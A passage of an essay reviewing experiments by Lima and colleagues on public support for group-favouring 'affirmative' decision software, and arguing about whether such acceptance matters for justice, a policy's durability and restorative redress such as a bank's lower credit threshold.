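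Before describing the software, the researchers told a third of the participants that the field had long treated some groups unjustly. They asked another third only to rate how fair the field was, and gave the rest neither task. Neither task significantly changed opinions of any type of software. But the researchers chose a sample size to detect an effect that explained about 4 per cent of the variation, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the political differences. In the hiring experiment, they also recruited the people who read about injustice a week after the others, which weakens that comparison.

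Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree about affirmative software because they disagree about who is marginalised. When asked to name marginalised groups, 82 per cent of participants mentioned racial minorities. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to name racial minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people. In the bail experiment, white participants named racial minorities less often than others did. The explanation is plausible, but the main analysis links politics and race separately to opinions about who is marginalised and to opinions about the software, so it does not show that changing someone's beliefs about who is marginalised would change their view of the software.

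The experiments also provide little evidence about support for the bank's lower threshold. The affirmative software favoured one of two similar people, whereas the threshold favours someone with a lower score, so support for it might well be weaker. The researchers also did not test a strong restorative case, in which an institution admits a particular wrong and offers to correct it. The participants read instead about injustice in a whole field. Someone who dislikes a general preference for Black patients could still approve of restoring the waiting time a patient lost because of a faulty kidney formula.

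### Whose acceptance matters

Popularity does not make a policy just. In a 1958 Gallup poll, only 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people, but laws against such marriages were still unjust. Likewise, the broad support for "fair" software in the experiments does not show that allocative equality is the right standard. Participants learned that the software treated similar people alike, but not whether the groups would remain unequal.

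Public acceptance matters more to whether a policy will last. The threshold may take decades to narrow the gap, so it has to survive changes of government. An American bank that started a race-based credit programme in reliance on the 2022 statement had to stop using race within five years. If a programme burdens present applicants first and the benefits come later, ending it early may leave the burdens without the benefits.

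Substantive equality also has a democratic reason for seeking consent, because people reasonably disagree about which disadvantages to correct and how much to spend, and those who will pay should have a say. This argument is weaker for restorative justice, because a debt is still owed when the debtor is reluctant to pay it. The opinions of the people the bank owes redress matter most there, since they can judge whether an offer acknowledges what happened to them, but a national survey would give their opinions no more weight than anyone else's.

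Lima and colleagues suggest that designers could emphasize the justice of affirmative software rather than its preference for a group. This is reasonable if the bank explains what it did and why the lower threshold is a remedy. But if the bank leaves out which group benefits, it would gain acceptance by hiding the part people disagree about, and applicants with a score of 57 would not know they had anything to challenge.
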